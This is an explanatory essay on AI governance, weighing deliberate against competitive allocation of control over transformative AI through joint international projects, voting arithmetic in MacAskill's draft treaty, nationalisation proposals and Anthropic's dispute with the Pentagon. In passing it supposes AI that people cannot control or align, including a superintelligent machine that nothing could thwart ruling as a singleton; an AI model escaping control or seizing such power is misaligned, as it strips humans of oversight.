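# Who should control transformative AI: deliberate choice or the outcome of competition

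## What it means to decide who controls transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to reshape the economy, the labour market and national security if fully used. This roughly follows the definition in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean much the same thing. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

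Who should control transformative AI is a question of AI governance, the field that studies the laws and institutions around AI. Deliberate allocation means that governments or other institutions assign control on purpose, through a treaty, a statute, a company charter or a public project. Control could also go to whoever comes out ahead in commercial and military rivalry, without anyone having decided that they should have it, which is default allocation.

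Control in this debate means the power to decide what developers train, what instructions a system follows, who may use it and when it stops. Engineers use the same word for the separate problem of whether anyone can get a very capable AI to follow instructions at all. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) separates the two in its list of policy goals, putting techniques that make AI behave as intended under one heading and the distribution of wealth and power under another. If the technical problem goes unsolved, nobody controls the AI and there is no control to allocate. A rushed contest over who gets control can also leave too little time and money for the technical work. But solving the technical problem would not settle who gives the orders, and if anything would make that question more pressing, because a reliably obedient AI would also obey a tyrant.

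### The layers of control over one model

Control over AI is divided among different parties. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, is a useful example because it had to disclose who holds power inside it when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

Claude runs on chips that Anthropic buys from other companies. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) put the company's chip contracts at about $800 billion. In July, AMD agreed to deliver two gigawatts of processors (buyers at this scale measure chips by the electricity they draw), with the first gigawatt due in early 2027. AMD will also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026). A supplier of that size can slow a developer down, or help a rival by supplying that rival first,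 but it has no say in how Claude answers a question.

Anthropic does not publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who had a copy and enough chips could run the model without Anthropic's permission.

Anthropic also writes its models' instructions. A frontier developer, meaning one that trains the most capable models of its time, writes a document, called a constitution or model specification, that sets out how its model should behave and whose wishes count. Control over the instructions therefore depends on who runs the company, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes voting control shared between trustees and founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a single special share, cast 50.1% of the votes on matters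 that go to stockholders in general, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's stock nor the founders' special share carries any right to profit. The profit belongs to ordinary shareholders, who cannot outvote the founders, and to holders of another class of stock, mostly business partners, who have almost no votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the full filing that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, and that the trust would run the company only once enough founders had left.

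The state gets involved when companies release their models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a review of new frontier models. The review is voluntary, lasts up to 30 days and gives the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's chief rival OpenAI restricted a new model at the administration's request. Hours later Anthropic announced that it had the administration's approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

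In July two unnamed people told CNBC that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official denied that it approves private releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). By October the administration had not published the framework behind its reviews, and Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

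Other states have less say than the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the White House wanted an American review to come first because the developers are American (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The US government can already use the Defense Production Act to make firms accept and prioritise its orders, as Bostrom notes, and it has further options to commandeer or expropriate them. It can also tax their profits. A foreign government has weaker tools. It can bar a product from its own market, buy shares, lobby Washington or, as a last resort, seize any data centres on its soil.

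Deciding who controls transformative AI means deciding who has the final say when these layers of control conflict. Usually they don't, and it hardly matters which one ranks highest. Someone could be entitled to most of a company's profits and have no say in how such a conflict is resolved.

### Residual control

No contract, statute or charter covers every case. In the economics of contracts, residual control is the right to decide whatever the document leaves open. If a lease covers rent and pets but not who may put an aerial on the roof, the owner usually decides.

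A powerful AI's principles are set out in its constitution. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note labelled as work in progress, the most obvious set-up gives the AI project's governing board the final say wherever the constitution is unclear and over any changes to it. By default, the project would then have ultimate control over its AI systems and any systems they build. The constitution's principles would bind the AI much more tightly than they would bind the board, which could both interpret and rewrite them.

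The less anyone can foresee, the more power lies with whoever decides what an agreement leaves open. Suppose several countries share an AI project and divide the votes by population, which looks fair now. Advanced AI could make very rapid population growth possible, including growth in the number of digital citizens, and Forethought points out that the fastest-growing country could then seize the project without breaking any rules. Somebody would have to decide whether the voting rule still applied, and the agreement might not specify who.

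The faster the transition to superintelligence, the more its outcome depends on the values and competence of the people who hold key posts at the time. Bostrom compares a fast transition to a military campaign, which nobody can run by issuing regulations because commanders in the field have to use their judgement. The question of who should control AI is therefore about who will hold those posts as well as about the written rules.

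The American review of new models may already be a small example. The June order gave the administration no power to block a launch, so the companies formally kept the right to choose who gets a new model. If CNBC's sources are right, the administration was making that choice within about six weeks. A formal right to decide gives its holder control only to the extent that the holder can refuse a government's request.

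### A scale, and a separate question about numbers

Any real allocation of control is partly deliberate and partly by default. Anthropic can win or lose a commercial race only because legislatures created corporations, shares and property rights, and governments also influence who wins through subsidies, tax breaks, antitrust policy and limits on chip exports. *The Choice Transition*, a 2024 essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, classes law and corporations as forces that people once chose and now cannot easily change, even when circumstances have changed. It classes market pressure and arms races as forces that nobody chose. The essay describes the boundary between the two groups as blurry, and a company that races under corporate law is subject to both.

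A treaty is a deliberate choice, but the stronger parties can still shape it. Forethought would give the members of a joint AI project weighted votes instead of one vote per country, partly because equal votes would give small countries far more power per person, and partly because the United States would find weighted votes easier to accept. It also thinks a fully global democracy is unlikely to be feasible, since the United States would lose too much power. These judgements take bargaining strength into account before any negotiations have begun.

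Control of transformative AI can be more or less deliberately chosen. According to Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, limited understanding, little concern for the long run and poor coordination stop people from steering history. People already have some understanding, concern and coordination, so the difference is one of degree. An arrangement is more deliberate the more its makers foresaw the result and chose it together.

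How many actors hold power is separate from how they came to hold it. A world is unipolar when one actor has decisive power and multipolar when several rivals do. The extreme unipolar case is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

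World government is only one kind of singleton. Others include a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nothing could thwart, or even a moral code that spread to everyone because people benefited from following it. A singleton could be as internally varied as a liberal democracy. Its advantage is that it can solve coordination problems, above all arms races, that independent powers may never solve. When an ordinary state goes wrong, rivals can overtake it, its people can leave, and better-run societies can serve as a model for reform. The danger of a bad singleton, in Bostrom's account, is that it has no neighbours to provide these checks.

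Whether control of transformative AI is decided deliberately or by competition is a separate question from whether one actor or several end up with it, though arguments on this subject often conflate the two. States could create a singleton, or single controller, by agreement, or one developer could become a singleton by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. A multipolar world could come from careful design or from a race that nobody won. Someone can therefore want a deliberate decision and still oppose concentrated power.

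### The argument for deciding in advance

The general case for deliberate allocation has four premises.

1. Somebody will end up in control whether or not anyone decides the matter. The first project to build AGI has to choose what constitution to give it, and in choosing it settles whom the system obeys. If legislatures stay out of it, they leave that choice to the project. An opponent can deny that there will be any such settlement: control may stay scattered among many holders and keep shifting between them.

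2. The settlement will be hard to undo. Rulers have so far needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers who could refuse to cooperate. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or of wider elites, and Bostrom thought that a singleton with such technology might last for ever. Opponents expect leads to erode and governments to fall, as before, so that an early winner would hold an advantage only for a while.

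3. Competition does not by itself favour safe holders, or holders whom most people would accept. Developers who race to be first have a reason to spend less on safety and to refuse delays for testing. The people exposed to the risk have no voice in the race either: the example that Bostrom and colleagues give is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence and bears her share of the danger anyway. The reply is that customers and investors punish recklessness, and that rivals check one another better than an overseer would.

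4. Institutions that exist, or that people could build in time, can do better. Forethought makes a version of this claim when it prefers government-led projects to private ones. Democracy is the best way of handling political power that anyone has tried, it argues, whereas nobody designed corporate governance for that purpose or tested it there. Opponents say that real institutions are slow, easy to capture and fond of power, and would bring about the concentration that they were supposed to prevent.

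The argument needs all four premises. Someone who accepts the first three but rejects the fourth has good reason to be frightened, but not to hand the matter to a government. The fourth premise is also the only comparative one, so listing the faults of competition cannot establish it. An advocate has to name an institution and show that it would do better than the likely default.

If the second premise is right and settlements are hard to undo, there is more reason to decide deliberately, but deciding wrongly also does more harm. A badly drafted treaty would be as hard to undo as a victory in a race.

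### Too early to know, too late to change

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the technology policy researcher David Collingridge described a general form of this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can still change its course easily, but nobody can predict its effects well enough to know what to change. Once the effects are plain, the technology has become entrenched, and changing course is slow and expensive.

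People who want to decide early would be writing rules for systems that do not exist yet, and would likely make mistakes such as choosing a voting rule that fails when the population grows rapidly. Others would let competition run and correct the outcome afterwards. But by the time they know what needs correcting, the winners may control the model weights and chip contracts, have influence over their government, and be able to refuse the correction.

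With most technologies, there is a period when people know enough to act and still can, but with AI this period may be very short. Bostrom and colleagues observe that international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to design and set up, and that governments in a hurry may adopt bad rules. If the change from AGI to superintelligence took months, a state that waited for clear evidence might have no time left to act on it.

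One response is to decide provisionally. Forethought wants any joint project to begin under an interim arrangement, with a binding duty to renegotiate after a set number of years, when AI could help design the next one. Bostrom, who favours private companies, also offers his proposal mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes that later decision-makers will understand the situation better. Deciding provisionally eases the problem of ignorance but does less to prevent entrenchment, because whoever holds power in the interim has to give it up when the term ends. Forethought concedes that if no outside body can check the holder by then, the holder could choose whether to do so.

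Views on who should control transformative AI fall into six groups. Several countries could jointly own one project. National governments could run their own projects or take control of the companies. A treaty could halt the development of superintelligence until states agree on rules. Private companies could keep developing it under public rules, with wide ownership. Many developers could compete openly. Rival states could hold one another in check through a balance of power.

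## One project owned jointly by several countries

Several governments could fund and oversee a single AI project together. The idea appeals mainly to people who fear both a race and whoever would win it.

If American, British and Japanese researchers work for the same project, their governments have no reason to race each other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race would leave less time for alignment, the work of making AI behave as intended, and would draw money and people away from it. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that pooling resources also gives the members a longer lead over everyone else, and that they can use some of it to proceed more cautiously. He thinks the time to slow down is during an intelligence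 explosion, a period in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress becomes very fast, because being able to pause for even a few months then could be hugely valuable.

Shared control should also make a dictatorship harder to set up. One ambitious leader may be able to do it through a national project, but in a joint project each government fears the others and will want checks before it signs. MacAskill adds that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader of a group is much safer than one leader picked at random. Shared control only helps if the checks work against the strongest member, which will probably host most of the data centres.

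A joint project could also give more of the world a stake in AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) argues that developing countries have little influence over global technology companies and are likely to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI. Countries that profit from the project would also have less reason to steal its model weights or rush out an unsafe rival.

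A joint project reduces racing only if it is far ahead or has no competitors, and it guards against autocracy only if the other members can stop the host country. Most of the plans leave at least one of these conditions unmet.

### From a European laboratory to a world monopoly

The phrase "CERN for AI" is named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many states fund together. The label is loose, and Miles Brundage concedes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that even his own definition doesn't specify the project's goals, member countries or how it would make decisions.

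The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has a more specific proposal. Its blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, describes an institution that would give top researchers autonomy and world-class resources to build AI that people can trust. Pataki and Reddel, two of the centre's researchers, put the cost at €30–35 billion and call the project the EU's best chance to have a say in how AI develops. The plan aims to help the EU catch up with leading AI developers. Adding another well-funded developer would not slow the others down, and might speed them up.

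The European Commission's president has called for a CERN for AI, but *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article on Science|Business, says the Commission's initiatives fall far short of that. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an even looser initiative to speed up science with AI, widen researchers' access to computing and try new ways of funding research, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). None of those aims requires governments to own a frontier model together.

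Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the AI companies. In a pilot, the members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would do it again with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years. Chipmakers would then sell their newest products preferentially, and perhaps eventually exclusively, to the partnership. Private companies would still be allowed to train frontier models, but they would lack the chips to do it alone.

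Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and some depend on the allies having real influence. Yet Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions, since consensus or equal votes could end in gridlock or in Washington being outvoted. The allies could object or leave. Leaving would hurt the project, because Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese companies dominate much of the chip supply chain. But the East Asian allies also rely on the United States to defend them against China. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, but the United States kept them out of the project's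 decisions and denied them the atomic bomb after the war.

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be a monopoly from the start. Hausenloy and colleagues want it to be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI, with a moratorium on all other training above a set amount of computing. They suggested a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in a training run. By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about twenty times as many, so the limit would have ruled out models like those already on sale in 2023. Governments would order cloud companies to refuse larger jobs, and would track chips. MAGIC would first build provably safe models that match existing ones, and would move on to more capable models only if it succeeded. Any state could join, and Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China championing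 the project together, perhaps with a site in Singapore. They leave aside whether states would agree to the moratorium.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that such wide membership makes secrets hard to keep. Under their proposal, scientists would work in separate groups on machines cut off from the internet, submit to monitoring of their private lives and risk prison for leaks. Every state could join the moratorium, but only a vetted few could take part in the most advanced research. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which about 130,000 people worked on, as proof that secrets can last, but the Soviet Union had spies inside it. Belfield notes that perhaps the most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship. Several of the others were Americans, so hiring from a single nation would not guarantee secrecy either. Belfield suggests putting the clusters in the United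 States and letting its security services run them, which would make recruitment somewhat harder and work somewhat slower. Vetting would cover finances and family ties, and staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones.

### MacAskill's draft treaty

MacAskill's plan gives the allies votes. It is modelled on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that set up the first global communications satellite system, and comes with a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as unfinished and part of a line of research that the organisation does not plan to pursue further.

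**Aims.** The project aims to build safe, secure and beneficial AGI. "Safe" means that people keep control of the AI and that it does not help anyone make, for instance, a new biological weapon. "Secure" means that even a hostile state's hackers could not steal the models. "Beneficial" means that the AI helps people to reason and cooperate, protects their rights and lets them live longer. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people do. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had achieved this.

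MacAskill's proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, would be an even more obvious choice for its role in that industry, but MacAskill leaves it out to make Chinese participation more likely. Other countries, including China, can buy in later, as can companies worth more than a trillion dollars. MacAskill does not propose China as a founder because he presumes that the United States would refuse.

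A country outside the project is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission and has not attacked a member. A country in good standing receives part of the profits, access to some of the models, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that breaks the conditions loses all AI-related trade.

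**What the project alone may train.** Members need the project's approval for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. They must also let inspectors verify that the model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research, since that ability could set off an intelligence explosion. The monopoly covers only models with that ability, so it is narrower than MAGIC's and leaves room for other large models. The project can change the limit as training methods improve.

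The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill would gladly accept in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project pause and resume development. But rivals would see the project speed up first, and would have to trust that the pauses would follow.

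MacAskill worries that such a project could be slow and bureaucratic and fall behind its competitors, or be incompetent and lose control of its AI. To address this, the plan would give the allies a say over only a few major decisions, including which company gets the contract, what limits apply to the AI's constitution, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. The United States could decide the rest by itself.

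### Who could pass or block a decision

Votes are proportional to shares in the project. The United States holds 52%, and the eight other founders hold 15% between them. The treaty reserves 10% for all countries in good standing, and later members can buy the remaining 23%. An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, and a major one needs two-thirds of the votes. The main text of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition.

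That omission matters a great deal. Suppose the eight smaller founders hold equal shares of just under 1.9%, countries buy the whole 23%, and every share carries a vote.

| Voting in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision, draft treaty | Major decision, main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | passes | fails | fails |
| United States and seven other founders | 65.1% | passes | fails | fails |
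| All nine founders | 67% | passes | passes | passes |
| United States and all later buyers | 75% | passes | passes | fails |
| United States, five other founders and all later buyers | 84.4% | passes | passes | passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | fails | fails | fails |

No decision can pass if the United States opposes it. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote, and the nine founders together have only a third of a percentage point more than that, so if one of them refuses, the United States needs votes from outside the group. Under the draft treaty, it could get all the votes it needs from later buyers, even if every other founder objected. Under the main text, any four founders can block a major decision, including four of the smaller ones that together would hold only 7.5% of the equity. The countries outside the founding group hold 33% of the vote, just short of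 the share needed to block a major decision, so they would need one founder to join them.

Companies can also buy shares, but without votes, and MacAskill does not specify whether non-voting or unsold shares count towards the total. If they don't, the United States would have more than 52% of the vote. Before the project sold any of the last 23% of shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty. MacAskill presumably doesn't intend this, since the plan puts the American vote at 52%, but a real treaty would have to rule it out.

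The United States would also hold most of the residual control. The draft lists major decisions and leaves all others to a simple majority, without naming anyone to decide whether a new question is major. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the United States could vote down any penalty against itself.

MacAskill therefore adds physical checks. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would require at least two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill concedes in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept the kill switches. A softer version would give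 each founder its own portion of the chips and the power to destroy only that portion. It's not clear how much the two-thirds rule would add, because a data centre normally has to unlock a model's weights to run it, and a host government could seize them at that point.

### What happened at Intelsat

In 1962 the US Congress set up COMSAT, a private company with some government influence, to build a global satellite system with other countries. The US government wanted a quick victory in the space race and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. Two years later the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes the speed of the agreement partly to the small number of parties. The Americans had kept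 the talks out of the United Nations, where they expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country.

Each member's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system. The United States began with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so on those decisions the Europeans could delay the Americans but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

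Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent in time for the moon landing in 1969. Talks on permanent terms opened that year, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself and gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. Intelsat later lost much of its business to regional satellites and then to fibre-optic cables, and the end of the Cold War removed the American government's political motive for supporting it. It became a private company in 2001.

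A country that is far ahead may still choose a joint venture. The United States could have built the satellites alone, and no ally forced it to share the project, but it wanted goodwill in developing countries and needed other countries to accept ground stations on their soil. It would need more from its allies for AI, because it depends on them for chips. Forethought thinks this could make a joint project more attractive to Washington but also slow the negotiations, since the Europeans settled quickly in 1964 partly because they had so little to bargain with. Even then, the permanent agreements took four years.

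Intelsat's separation of military and commercial use is harder to apply to AGI. Armed forces built their own classified satellites and left the commercial system to Intelsat, but the same AGI could run a business, plan a military campaign and write a cyberattack. Forethought suggests giving full technical access to a few trusted founders and less to everyone else, which makes the project safer to share but also reduces how much of it is shared.

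Intelsat lost its dominance because others were free to launch satellites and lay cables, whereas an AGI treaty would restrict the competition that might weaken its monopoly.

### A temporary treaty with fixed votes

MacAskill copies Intelsat's two-stage approach. His draft treaty is explicitly interim, and permanent arrangements must follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. One reason for this is the hope that AI will help people design something better. Another is that a temporary deal is easier to sign. Under Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, the Americans got control over the early choices, above all the type of satellite, and the Europeans got a promise of new talks.

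That bargain rested on a shared expectation that the American lead would shrink. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to trade away its later influence if its lead in AI grows instead. The deadline looks long for the same reason. If superintelligence follows AGI within months, the allies could be renegotiating with a country that had largely run a superintelligent project for more than four years.

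Weighted votes matter because, with one vote per country, Forethought estimates that about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixing the weights when the treaty is signed guards against runaway population growth, but votes could become very disproportionate as populations grow at different rates. There is less time for this to happen under a treaty that lasts only a short time, so fixed votes are much easier to defend in an interim treaty than in a permanent one.

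### China and the other countries outside

China could buy at most 23% of the project, which is too little to block anything alone. In return it would have to stop its largest independent training runs and trust an organisation in which the United States has a majority, so it might prefer to race. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

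Belfield expects a joint project to frighten Beijing less than a purely American one. A single leader could plan a surprise attack in secret, but a plan that needed the agreement of allies and companies would be hard to keep from leaking. The partnership could also send China edited versions of its risk assessments. This argument depends on the allies' ability to refuse, though, and the United States makes most of the decisions in both Belfield's plan and MacAskill's.

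A broader body could include China from the beginning. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) sketches one with support from the United Nations, a coalition of governments and private companies, and lists ten challenges to it, including international cooperation and the centralisation of power. MacAskill thinks that a UN-led project would be more legitimate but less feasible, and prone to stalemate in the Security Council. Rendall and colleagues note that plans for an international monopoly face some of the obstacles that defeated the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. They have more hope for joint research on safety alone. Such research would not settle who controls superintelligence, but it would make whoever deploys it first more likely to know how to align it.

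The most serious objection to a joint monopoly is that it might become too powerful. Forethought thinks the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government, and concedes that outsiders would find a coalition harder to restrain than a single country. A coalition would have more military and economic power, might contain the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer countries outside to resist it.

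Forethought still prefers control by a coalition of democracies to control by either one country or the whole world. It argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold more. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people considered rule by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern, against 31% in the countries most likely to join. The arithmetic is a reasonable measure of how many different moral views are heard, but it does little to make the arrangement legitimate to the billions left out, and MacAskill acknowledges that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population.

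MacAskill has also become more hesitant about the whole idea since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If he is right about either, there is less reason to accept the dangers of a monopoly.

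## National projects and state control of AI companies

A single government can act without first negotiating shares and votes with eight others. It could merge its AI companies into one national project, buy or seize them, or leave them privately owned and give them orders.

The case for state control usually starts from the fact that voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. If transformative AI can win wars, directing it is a power that democracies normally reserve for elected leaders and the armed forces under them. A constitution, courts and a legislature also restrain those leaders. The argument weakens if the project is secret, because voters can't punish officials for decisions they never hear about.

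States are also better than companies at keeping secrets from other states. They can vet staff, run counterintelligence and guard buildings, which would make model weights harder to steal. But a government can offer this protection without owning the company. Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance from the Pentagon after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and it remained a private company.

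Some people in the industry expect the state to step in regardless of what anyone prefers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mused in public that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, had spent six months warning technology executives that the government would nationalise their companies. If they are right, a planned takeover would be better than one improvised in a crisis, when officials would have no time to design checks on themselves.

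### From a Manhattan Project to confiscation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined these arguments in 2024 in "The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to be considering a Manhattan Project for AGI by 2026 or 2027, and to decide that it needed one. He thought that no start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that none should have command of it. The companies might keep their names and shareholders, but he imagined AI developers and cloud companies working as contractors on what was in effect a military project, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon.

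In November of that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. It asked for long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the highest priority rating for defence supplies. Both measures would have made the companies faster but left open who would give orders to the AI once it existed, which is a large omission given that the army ran the original Manhattan Project.

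The calls for nationalisation in 2026 came mostly from the American left and were more about the companies' owners than about China. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that a handful of rich men should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. Ackerman objected to a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would have regulators block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Many readers took the column for a bailout proposal. Ackerman reposted it in November as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), replying that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act as leverage.

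The Act is poorly suited to nationalising AI companies. It lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', which is far less than taking over a company, and the Fifth Amendment requires fair compensation when the state takes private property for public use. Using the Act is also politically difficult, because in February 2026 the Trump administration had threatened to use it against Anthropic to remove limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Ackerman fears the companies partly because they are becoming part of the security state, but nationalisation would put that state in charge of them.

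Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would wait for the companies to fail and then split each one in two. The part that develops models would become a national laboratory under Congress, and the data centres would become regulated utilities like water and electricity, with local or regional owners. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil-service pay or leave. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise makes public ownership a condition of any bailout. Schneier and Sanders regard AGI as a fanciful goal and want public laboratories to drop it, so their plan is designed for a useful public service. It leaves open who should command an AI that could overpower other states, and it would take effect only if the technology had disappointed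 investors.

Adam Thierer rejects state control of any kind in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, also warned against nationalisation and even against government equity stakes, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026).

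### Control without ownership

The US government can get much of what it would want from a national project while AI companies stay private. Convergence Analysis, an AI policy group, called this "soft nationalization" in 2024 and thought it more likely than a government takeover.

The mildest way for a government to control an AI company is to buy from it and attach conditions. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* calls that chump change compared with the billions that the navy pays for submarines or that a company like OpenAI spends. The money alone gives the government little influence. Banning a developer from dealing with the government's other suppliers is a far stronger threat, since many of the developer's largest customers and partners also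 work for the Pentagon.

Security clearances also give officials leverage over AI developers. A developer that wants classified work has to accept vetting of its staff and premises, and the government can revoke their clearances. The Defense Production Act gives the government stronger powers, though it is not clear whether these include forcing a developer to change its terms of use or retrain a model.

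Officials could also work inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Inspectors at an AI developer could see a dangerous training run while it was under way, whereas the voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June happens shortly before release. A statute would have to give inspectors the power to stop a run.

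Soft nationalisation is quick, cheap and easy to reverse, but it makes it hard to find out who is responsible. If a national laboratory builds something terrible, its director can be dismissed and a minister questioned, whereas if a company does so after private conversations with the White House, each can blame the other. Officials who steer companies by threats also have to keep making them, and eventually a company will refuse to comply.

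### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every AI contract include similar wording.

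Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, because it thought that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human supervision and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. In public he appealed to democracy, saying that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", would decide what the armed forces do.

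The dispute was over a clause in a contract. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and couldn't alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had it. It could have sued over a breach or withheld later models, but it would first have had to learn of the breach. In practice, once Claude was delivered, the military largely controlled how it was used.

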